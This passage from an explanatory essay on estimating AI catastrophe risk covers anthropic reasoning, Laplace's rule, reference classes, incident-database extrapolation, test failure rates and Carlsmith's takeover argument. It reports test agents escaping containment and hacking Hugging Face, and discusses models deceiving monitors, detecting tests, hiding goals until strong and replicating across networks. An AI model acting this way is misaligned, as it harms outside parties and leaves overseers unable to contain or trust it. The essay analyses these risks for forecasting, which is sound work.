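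The same formula rules out very little when the survival record starts with modern AI. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, took off around 2012. With the one-in-ten threshold, fourteen years of survival exclude only annual risks above about 15%, or about 80% over a decade. That limit doesn't exclude Hubinger's 10% over a decade, or even a figure several times as high. It also assumes that the risk has been constant since 2012, which few people on either side believe.

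### Whether survivors can learn from having survived

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) objects to inferring risk from survival at all. Nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the histories people can observe are a biased sample of those that could have happened.

The simplest example in "Anthropic Shadow" is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of occurring in a given million years and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Half of all histories contain no eruption, and another 5% contain an eruption that people survived. Among histories with survivors, the share with an eruption is therefore 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. A geologist who used that frequency as the probability of an eruption would underestimate the true chance by a factor of 5.5. As the chance of surviving an eruption approaches zero, this factor grows without limit.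 The paper concludes that past frequencies deserve no confidence for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

The 2019 paper tests whether such a bias could undermine its bound. It adds a step between the first *Homo sapiens* and the first people able to study their own past, and calculates the likelihoods on the assumption that humanity reached that step before dying out. If the step can happen by chance at any time, the correction is small however rare the step is. The 1 in 14,000 becomes about 1 in 12,000, and the 1 in 87,000 becomes about 1 in 53,000. The correction is small because, if extinction rates were very high, the few lineages that produced scientists would mostly be ones that did so unusually fast, and their scientists would look back on a much shorter past than ours do.

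The bias becomes severe only if a species needs a nearly fixed period, close to 200,000 years, to develop science. The paper considers this implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, which suggests that the timing of such developments isn't fixed.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is needed, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence. Suppose geologists examine eleven periods of a million years and find one eruption, which humanity survived. The probability of that record is about 0.05% if the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 per period, and about 3.9%, or 72 times as high, if the chance is 1 in 11. The 10% chance of surviving the eruption is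 the same in both cases and cancels out. The record therefore supports a chance close to the observed frequency, with no need to multiply by 5.5.

Thomas argues that his opponents take survival for granted and then consider what the eruptions show, although survival is itself strong evidence that eruptions are rare. He imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen humanity die out, so no selection effect applies to her, and she can use its long survival as evidence of low risk. An Earthling who knows the same history should reach the same estimate. Thomas makes a similar criticism of the 2019 paper's test. Including all the evidence in the calculation restores the original bound, even if science does take a fixed 200,000 years.

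Jessica Taylor reaches a similar conclusion about the Cold War in the blog post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*. She compares a world in which a cold war has a 99% chance of killing everyone with an equally plausible one in which the chance is 10%. The probabilities of survival are 1% and 90%, so people who find themselves alive afterwards should favour the safer world by 90 to 1. She gets this answer under both main theories of how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random pick from everyone who ever exists. Under the self-indication assumption, they also give extra weight to worlds with more people in them.

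The two theories agree here because Taylor gives every surviving world the same total population. If some surviving worlds have much longer futures than others, self-sampling makes the shorter ones more probable, since a person picked at random from a world with a vast future population would probably have been born later than we were. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, found that this reasoning, known as the doomsday argument, had been used to support anything from a 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years to a 20% chance within a century. They gave it their lowest score for rigour. *How to Select Observers* (2020) shows that the argument works only under a set of special assumptions, most of which it describes as somewhat unreasonable.

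The debate isn't over. *A Pin and a Balloon* accepts the anthropic shadow and estimates that it could shorten the Earth's habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose another theory, in which a person's evidence is both that someone with exactly their memories exists and that they are that person.

Thomas's argument seems right for the models he discusses, but it makes little difference for AI. The survival record for AI is too short to provide much evidence under either view, and a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would leave most people alive to record it.

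### The rule of succession

The bound gives a ceiling on the risk but no best estimate. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to get one in the eighteenth century. Suppose that an event has the same unknown probability *p* in every trial, and that before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After *n* trials without the event, the probability that it happens in the next one is the average of *p*, weighted by how well each value predicts the record:

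∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The result is the same as if the observer had seen two more trials, one with the event and one without. The chance of at least one event in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

If a trial is a year without an AI catastrophe, the answer depends on when the count begins:

| Start of the count | Years so far | Next year | Next ten years |
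|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, the rise of deep learning | 14 | 6% | 40% |
| 1956, the founding of AI as a field | 70 | 1.4% | 12% |
| The first modern humans | 200,000 | 0.0005% | 0.005% |

The arithmetic is the same in every row, yet the estimates for next year differ by a factor of more than 12,000. The last row counts 200,000 years, most of them in the Stone Age, as successful tests of AI safety. Starting in 1956, as the middle row does, means assuming that a program from that year was as likely to cause a catastrophe as a model released this year. Starting in 2012 is more reasonable, but it still equates that year's image classifiers with present systems. Someone who thinks the danger begins only with superintelligence would count zero trials so far, and the rule would then give 50% for the first year.

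The 12% in the middle row is close to Hinton's and Hubinger's figures, but only by coincidence. In 1966, the same rule would have given a 48% chance of an AI catastrophe by 1976.

The trouble comes from assuming that all values of *p* are equally likely at the start, which gives the event a 50% chance in the first trial. Tom Davidson addressed this problem in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, though he was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than a catastrophe. AGI here means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Counting from 1956, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson replaced the initial 50% with values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, chosen by considering how often other ambitious technologies succeed. If the initial chance is 1 in *X*, the estimate after *n* trials without the event is 1/(*X*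 + *n*). With *X* = 300, seventy uneventful years lower the annual chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%.

Davidson also varied what counted as a trial. With his central values, counting calendar years gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, counting years of work by researchers gave 8%, and counting growth in computing power gave 15%. The last two are higher because both quantities were growing fast, so the period to 2036 would contain many more trials than an earlier period of the same length. His overall estimate was 8%, with plausible alternatives from 1% to 18%, and he offered it as a starting point to be updated on other evidence. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a later explanation of the method, rejected it even as a starting point, arguing that there is no clear sense in which AI research had a "first trial".

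Ignorance about an event is no reason to give it a 5% chance, let alone 50%. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines someone who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption within fifty years, because 1% would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%, some 700 times lower. Laplace applied his rule to whether the sun will rise tomorrow, but added that anyone who understands why it rises should be far more confident than the rule implies. Knowledge of the mechanism overrides the count of past cases, but people disagree about the mechanism for an AI catastrophe.

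### Four comparisons for AI

Instead of counting years, people can compare AI with earlier events of a similar kind.

Many people who fear an AI takeover point to what happened to other species when a more capable one arrived. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* reports that about 543 vertebrate species have disappeared since 1900, roughly 2% of the 29,400 it evaluated. The paper would expect only nine of them to go extinct in 150 years at the natural rate. Every other human species is extinct, and *Homo sapiens* probably caused some of those extinctions. The base rate therefore rises from roughly 2% to 100% when the reference class narrows from vertebrates to other human species.

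Comparing AI systems to *Homo sapiens* assumes they will act as a rival population with aims of their own. It doesn't assume hostility, since people destroy many species just by clearing land. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's account well. But developers design AI systems, test them before release and own the buildings they run in, while Neanderthals had no such control over *Homo sapiens*. Anyone who thinks developers can shape what AI systems pursue has good reason to reject this reference class.

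Those who expect AI to be a normal technology prefer to compare it with industrial revolutions. Agriculture, steam power, electricity and computing all transformed society, and none caused a global catastrophe as defined here. Even the Second World War, fought with industrial weapons, killed only about 3% of the world's population. But with only four cases, Laplace's rule still gives a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe in the next, so reassurance needs other grounds, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that adoption will be slow. The comparison also depends on whose experience is used. Factory workers remained necessary to the industrial economy and gained political power, while horses lost most of the work people had kept them for. Kulveit and his colleagues fear that AI will put people in the horses' position.

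Dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are a natural reference class for AI misuse or accidents. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. After 81 years without nuclear war, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 1.2% for one in the next year. The probability of a resulting global catastrophe is lower, because not every nuclear war would cause one. Using this class means assuming that people decide whether to use the technology. A warhead does not acquire resources or resist being dismantled, so the record has little bearing on a takeover by AI.

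Even when researchers agree on how a technology could cause disaster, estimates based on historical data may differ enormously. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on modified flu viruses starts a pandemic. Both multiply the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that it escapes and spreads, but the results differ by a factor of more than ten million.

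Extrapolating from smaller harms doesn't avoid the problem. titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a regular statistical curve, and extends the curve to the whole human population. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within fifty years, but titotal advises readers not to take the number very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. Counts of AI incidents would be an even weaker basis for this calculation, because they include far fewer deaths to fit a curve to and future systems may be dangerous in ways that existing ones are not.

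Sceptics often place warnings about AI in a class of failed predictions of doom. If a hundred people have predicted the end of the world and all of them were wrong, Laplace's rule gives the next prediction about a 1% chance. This comparison assumes that such warnings come mainly from human psychology or culture, and so carry little information about the danger they describe. It makes no claim about how AI works. The assumption may hold for preachers who named a date, but it is less convincing for warnings that rest on a physical argument. Warnings that led people to prevent the harm would also count as failures. The class mixes predictions with very different stakes and deadlines, so anyone can raise or lower the failure rate by choosing which predictions to include.

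### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. A sixty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of sixty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, and each class has a different death rate. An insurer would like to use the death rate for sixty-year-old smokers who run marathons, but narrower classes contain fewer people, and the narrowest contains only the person being insured.

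The reference class problem is usually raised against defining probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects the other main interpretations, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Some versions escape it, but he calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. Someone who calls 10% a credence without naming a reference class still has to explain why anyone else should act on it. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) makes a similar point about medicine, where the hard question is which objective facts should constrain a credence about one patient.

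*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for people who make many predictions, because errors in the choice of class show up when the predictions fail. But the paper accepts that these tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case. This limits their use here, since an existential catastrophe caused by AI could happen only once.

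Tetlock is more optimistic. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and the journalist Dan Gardner argue that no event is entirely unique, and that good forecasters look for comparison classes even when an event seems to have no precedent. Their examples include the hunt for the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony and the 2015 standoff between Greece's new government and its creditors. A forecaster can start from how often similar fugitives are caught, or how often such standoffs end in default, and then adjust for the details of the case. Using several classes helps the forecaster avoid relying too heavily on one vivid story.

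Tetlock's advice is also useful for AI, since a forecaster who considers all four comparisons will notice that "machines have always created new jobs" and "more intelligent species displace less intelligent ones" are both selective. But the forecaster still has to weight the comparisons, and the weights in effect set the prior on takeover, which will be high if displaced species get most of the weight and low if electricity does. Weighting hardly matters for fugitives, because the same kinds of police work usually catch them, but the four classes for AI share no such mechanism.

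Reference classes are easier to find for narrower questions. There are many cases of companies releasing products despite internal safety warnings, of governments regulating an industry before or after its first major accident, and of intruders staying undetected in computer networks for months. Each of these frequencies could inform the estimate for one step toward a catastrophe, though none is the probability of the catastrophe itself.

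## Smaller AI incidents and test results as evidence about larger harm

AI has not caused a global catastrophe, but it has caused many smaller harms, and developers see further failures in tests. Great earthquakes are too rare to count in most regions, so seismologists estimate their rate from frequent small earthquakes. If a similar method worked for AI, people could estimate the risk without first agreeing on a mechanism.

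### Extending a severity curve

An analyst measures the size of past events, fits a curve to how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, and extends the curve beyond the largest event on record. The curve is often a power law, in which the share of events of size *x* or more is proportional to *x*^(−(α−1)). The constant α sets how steeply the curve falls.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this method to ask how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were. Their database lists 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007. By their count the attack on New York killed 2,749 people, while the next largest, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500. They left New York out and fitted a power law to the attacks with at least ten deaths. This gave an α of about 2.4, which means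 that attacks with ten times as many deaths are about 25 times rarer. On the fitted curve, each deadly attack has a 1 in 37,000 chance of killing 2,749 people or more. The chance of at least one such attack in the whole period is then

1 − (1 − 1/37,000)^13,274 ≈ 30%.

Two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, fall faster than a power law at very large sizes. Statistical tests could not establish which of the three was right. The table shows what each curve implies for the past, and for 2012–2021 under three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks per year.

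| Fitted tail | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The choice of curve changes the historical estimate by a factor of almost three. When the researchers also used the data to estimate where the tail begins, the power law gave 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. The forecasts vary even more, from 4% to 94%, mostly because nobody knew how many attacks to expect. The annual number of attacks had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006.

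Still, the method worked for its original purpose. All three curves imply that an attack of this size was not a freak event, and data that stop in 1998 lead to a similar conclusion, so a government could have worked this out before 2001. But the extrapolation was short, since the New York attack was less than six times as deadly as the one in Sinjar. A global catastrophe that killed 800 million people would be more than a million times as deadly as Sinjar. titotal points out that the exponent of the terrorism curve, which sets its steepness, has varied between 1.5 and 3 over time. Extending the curve from ten deaths to 800 million with those two exponents gives probabilities that differ by a factor of about 700 billion.

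The method also treats attacks as independent draws from one unchanging process. Other statisticians questioned this assumption when the journal published the study (Paddock 2013, *Editorial*). Clauset and Woodard agreed that it would be foolish to believe it in a strong sense, but found that it held reasonably well for worldwide attacks over forty years.

### What incident databases count

To draw such a curve for AI, an analyst needs a fairly complete list of incidents and a measure of how bad each one was. Two of the best-known public lists are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AIID, and 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor, where a hazard is an event that could plausibly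 have led to an incident.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers alleged harms and near harms that involve an AI system. Volunteers send in reports, mostly news articles, and human editors check them. 123 named contributors supplied 84% of the submissions. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. It processes them in four-day windows, so it may count an incident again if newspapers cover it again a week later.

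Before an incident reaches either list, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and the database has to pick up the report. A shocking chatbot reply to an American user easily meets these conditions, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never appear. This reporting bias also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that reports increase when AI gets more public attention, but that individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger.

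Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to measure the bias, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with the AIID's entries on self-driving vehicles from 2019 to early 2025. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). The researchers also used each series to assign every month a phase of risk, such as rapid expansion. The two series gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

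Even a complete count would mix up how dangerous AI is with how much people use it. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans had about 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 12 million in 2025. In about 2.4 million of these in 2024, and 4 million in 2025, the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to 33%, while matching AIID entries rose from two to twelve. (The estimates apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, so they are rough.)

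Severity is even harder to extrapolate. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had rated from 0 to 5 on several kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5. The ratings rank incidents by severity but don't specify how much worse a 5 is than a 4. If each level meant ten times the loss, incidents would become roughly three times rarer with every tenfold increase in loss. If each level meant twice the loss, they would become about fifty times rarer. The data fit both assumptions equally well. For a loss a million times larger than a typical 5, the first assumption gives a frequency about 1,300 times lower than that of level-5 incidents, and the second gives one about 20 billion times lower.

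### Why the tail may not continue

The nearest published fits use other kinds of data. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 cyber incidents that each hit several organisations. They measured size by the number of victims, and under their power law, incidents ten times as large are five to seven times rarer. The largest incident in the data was the theft of files through the MOVEit transfer software. Under the power law, an incident 100 times that size would happen about once every 206 years. But when they refitted the curve to random resamples of the data, the standard deviation of that estimate was 621 years. Other curves fitted slightly but not significantly better, and the researchers kept the power law because they wanted a worst case.

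*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested extrapolation directly on AI models. The study put 10,000 factual questions to 21 language models and scored their errors by severity, from harmless slips to outright fabrication. Wang then fitted a severity curve to each model's errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. Only four of the 21 predictions came within a factor of 1.5 of the true number, and 17 were too low. The curves were about equally steep for easy and hard questions, but the hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. Extrapolation can therefore fail when a system moves to harder tasks, even if the tail of the severity distribution keeps its shape.

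The first reason to distrust a curve fitted to AI incidents is that the kinds of AI system involved keep changing. Clauset and Woodard had forty years of data on terrorist attacks, and guns and bombs remained the usual weapons throughout. The AI incident record covers little more than a decade and combines warehouse robots, self-driving cars, chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own). By the time one generation of agents has been involved in enough incidents to fit a curve, developers will have replaced that generation.

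The other reason is that the feared mechanism may not produce small takeovers before a large one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI too weak to win a conflict with humans has a strong incentive to behave well until it is strong enough. If so, there would be no small takeovers from which to estimate the rate of large ones.

A catastrophe can also lie beyond a threshold without any AI hiding its intentions. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, analyses systems in which a small random change near a critical point sets off a sudden, large transition. One possible case involves the "self-sovereign" agents that OpenAI's Dean Ball describes in an essay covered in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Such agents would earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks. Suppose that each one sets up *R* others, on average,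 before somebody shuts it down. If *R* is below 1, an outbreak that starts with a single agent reaches an average total of

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

agents. That is two agents when *R* is 0.5 and ten when *R* is 0.9. Above 1 the sum has no limit, and an outbreak can grow until it runs out of computers or people find a new way to stop it. Nobody could learn this by extending a curve through outbreaks that all happened at *R* = 0.5. They would do better to track *R* itself, because outbreaks get visibly larger as it approaches 1. That warning is useful only if *R* rises slowly, and a single new model could take it from 0.5 to 2.

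These objections apply to some mechanisms more than others. Misuse has small versions, since a criminal who uses AI to attack one hospital is doing on a small scale what a larger group might do to a country. Infrastructure accidents have small versions too, so a severity curve could be informative for both if the records improved. Gradual disempowerment poses a different problem, because its early harms would be slow and spread over many people, and incident databases are most likely to miss such harms.

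### A near miss: the Hugging Face intrusion

Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, are more common than disasters and so provide more data. When engineers understand a system well, they can estimate the rate of accidents by multiplying the rate of near misses by the chance that the remaining safeguards fail. Twenty near misses a year, each with a 1 in 100 chance of becoming an accident, imply one accident every five years on average.

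*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The European Union's legal definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has happened. California's includes some events without harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

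The best-known near miss so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them an unreleased research model. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models worked as agents in an isolated environment with certain safeguards switched off. They got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributes the intrusion to the models' attempts to solve the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part but found it "mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously", as Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*.

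People who fear an AI takeover see the intrusion as a precursor because the agents found an unknown flaw, escaped their environment and attacked an outside company, all of which an AI trying to take control might need to do. The agents' earlier behavior had also given some warning. In May they used the same internal software to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. OpenAI itself called the intrusion a "warning shot", a phrase in the headline of Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026). Axios reports that the company paused some development of new models.

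Those who expect AI to be a normal technology can see the same event as a contained fault. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards to measure what the models could do. Its staff detected the behaviour and investigated, and according to the report, the guardrails on its public products would have flagged it as unsafe. On this view, the intrusion is a reason to improve containment during testing, but it is weak evidence about the probability of a catastrophe.

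On either reading, we cannot estimate a useful accident rate from the event, because one event in a year is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from one every forty years to more than five a year. The two sides also disagree far more about the other factor, the chance that the remaining safeguards fail. For a takeover, nobody has seen those safeguards tested against a model that is trying to defeat them for its own long-term goals.

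It helps to ask what the intrusion shows about each disputed question separately. On whether current models pursue hidden long-term goals, it is weak evidence, because it fits Barak's bounded misalignment, in which a model breaks limits to finish its assigned task, about as well as it fits the early stages of Yudkowsky and Soares's account. On whether a leading developer can keep a capable model inside a test environment, it is much stronger evidence, and it is bad news. Someone could reasonably raise their estimate for accidents and misuse a good deal after July 2026 and their estimate for a deliberate takeover only a little. (Some forecasting panels put probabilities on a first major AI harm event, which avoids extending a curve but still leaves them to judge what such an event would show.)

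### Failure rates in tests

A developer can log every run of a model in a test, so it knows the exact denominator, which incident databases lack. Suppose a developer builds a test environment with deliberate weaknesses, and a new model uses credentials or files from outside it in 3% of scenarios, compared with 40% for the previous model. Because the scenarios were chosen to elicit this behavior, the rate in ordinary use could be far lower than 3%, though it could be higher for some kinds of work that the scenarios left out.

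Even a perfectly measured rate would be only one of three factors. If *N* is the number of times people run the model, *f* the share of runs with an unsafe act, and *c* the chance that one such act leads to a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is

*N* × *f* × *c*.

Suppose people run the model a billion times and *f*, the share of runs in which it acts unsafely, really is 3%. There will be 30 million unsafe acts. If *c* is the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 3% when *c* is one in a billion and 0.003% when *c* is one in a trillion. The test measures *f* but not *c*, which depends on the mechanism.

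For the same reason, the fall from 40% to 3% doesn't show that the risk of catastrophe fell thirteenfold. The risk would have fallen that much if a catastrophe would come from the kind of shortcut the test provokes. But a model that behaves well until it can win would also score well on the test, so if a catastrophe would come from such a model, the improvement is almost no evidence that the risk fell.

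Sometimes a model passes every run. Statisticians then use the rule of three, which follows from the same reasoning as the bound from humanity's survival. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Rates that make this chance less than 5% are implausible, and the borderline rate is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Zero failures in 10,000 runs puts an upper bound of about 0.03% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion runs would still produce 300,000 failures. (The estimate from Laplace's rule would be about 100,000.) To lower the bound to one failure in a billion runs, a developer would need about three billion runs without a failure.

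Whether 300,000 failures would matter depends again on *c*. They are a nuisance if each one means a deleted file, but if one of them could give a terrorist group the missing step for a biological weapon, 10,000 clean runs are far too few. The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble real use, but some users will deliberately search for prompts that make a model fail.

A model that recognises tests violates this assumption more seriously. Suppose that in 95% of the 10,000 clean runs, the model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. This wouldn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result. But if an evaluator counted only the other 500 runs, the bound would rise from 0.03% to 0.6%. The evaluator might have to exclude some of those 500 too, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

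If a model with a hidden goal would pass every test it recognised, it would be as likely as a safe model to get a clean record on those tests. The likelihood ratio would stay at 1 however many tests were run, so more runs would not help evaluators tell the two apart. They would need a different kind of evidence, such as a way to read a model's goals from its internal workings, or tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use.

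Tests are more informative about abilities. If an AI model tries hard to break into a well-defended network and fails in every run, that is evidence against any route to catastrophe that requires it to succeed, though a later model might succeed. Some risk models use test scores as inputs for particular steps, but estimates for the other steps have to come from elsewhere.

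## Step-by-step decomposition: Carlsmith's argument and its reviewers

Once every step has an estimate, an exact rule combines them. For events *A*, *B* and *C*,

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A* and *B*),

and longer chains follow the same pattern. The best-known use of the rule for AI is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy, splits one mechanism, takeover by misaligned systems, into six premises. His probabilities for them multiply to about 5% by 2070.

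### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world accurately enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve.

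| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
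| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for timelines comes from forecasts of AI progress that Carlsmith does not defend in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He gives 80% for incentives because he expects planning and strategic awareness to help with many tasks that people want done. The remaining 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do those tasks without either property.

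Carlsmith finds alignment difficulty much harder to judge. Developers select systems that score well on measurable tests, without directly controlling or understanding what those systems aim at, so a perfectly safe system is hard to build. But the premise concerns only the situations a system would meet after deployment. Developers can limit its abilities and surroundings, and training hard against visible power-seeking may remove much of it. A dangerous system must also seem worth deploying. It might deceive its developers, but only if it has longer-term goals, stands to gain from deployment and escapes detection. Even without deception, a company might deploy it because it is profitable and the company overrates its own control, or because a competitor is about to deploy something similar.

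The trillion dollars in the fourth premise is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith thinks damage on that scale is 65% likely if the earlier premises hold, because developers will then be building tempting but dangerous systems. The other 35% covers warning shots (smaller failures that lead people to act in time) and companies' ordinary reasons for avoiding expensive mistakes. The loss of all human control is a much larger step, because an AI would need resources such as money, computing power, and human helpers or automated factories, and people would be trying to stop it. Carlsmith gives 95% to the final premise, that this loss of control would ruin the future, but admits he has thought little about it.

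Small changes in the probabilities assigned to the premises have a large effect on the overall probability. Taking ten percentage points off each one lowers the overall probability to 1.6%, and adding ten to each (with the last capped at 100%) raises it to 13%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

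In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to over 10%. If he had changed only the disempowerment premise, it would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%. He had already told Nate Soares of MIRI, one of his reviewers, that he was thinking of revising that premise, because the worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage may largely be the ones where it goes on to take over. In his most recent statement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in the "double-digit" range and writes that a close study of the best alignment plan he knows has made him more pessimistic. This estimate has no deadline and is not limited to the six premises, so it can't be compared directly with the original 5%.

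Companies are now spending heavily to build AI agents, so someone might treat the first two premises as certain. Leaving the probabilities of the other four unchanged then gives about 10%. But those probabilities would probably change. If APS systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had less time to work on alignment, and there will be more years before 2070 in which something could go wrong.

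### Where the reviewers disagree

Twelve invited reviewers, including philosophers, forecasters and alignment researchers, gave their own probabilities. Two are anonymous. The overall figures are also the reviewers' own, so they may not equal the product of the probabilities in each row.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
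|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | — | 95% | — | — | 95% (covers the last three) | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
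| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | — | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | — | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

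The highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest, although the median is about 3%, not far from Carlsmith's own figure.

Most of the extreme gap between Kokotajlo and Thorstad comes from two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Kokotajlo's figures for these are 750 and 190 times Thorstad's, while his figures for incentives and high-impact failures are only 4.5 and 3 times Thorstad's. They almost agree on timelines and give the same probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. The same two premises contribute most to the smaller gap between Kokotajlo, whose premises multiply to 44%, and Garfinkel, whose premises multiply to 0.4%. Of that factor of about 100, alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 5, disempowerment 3.2 and timelines 2.6.

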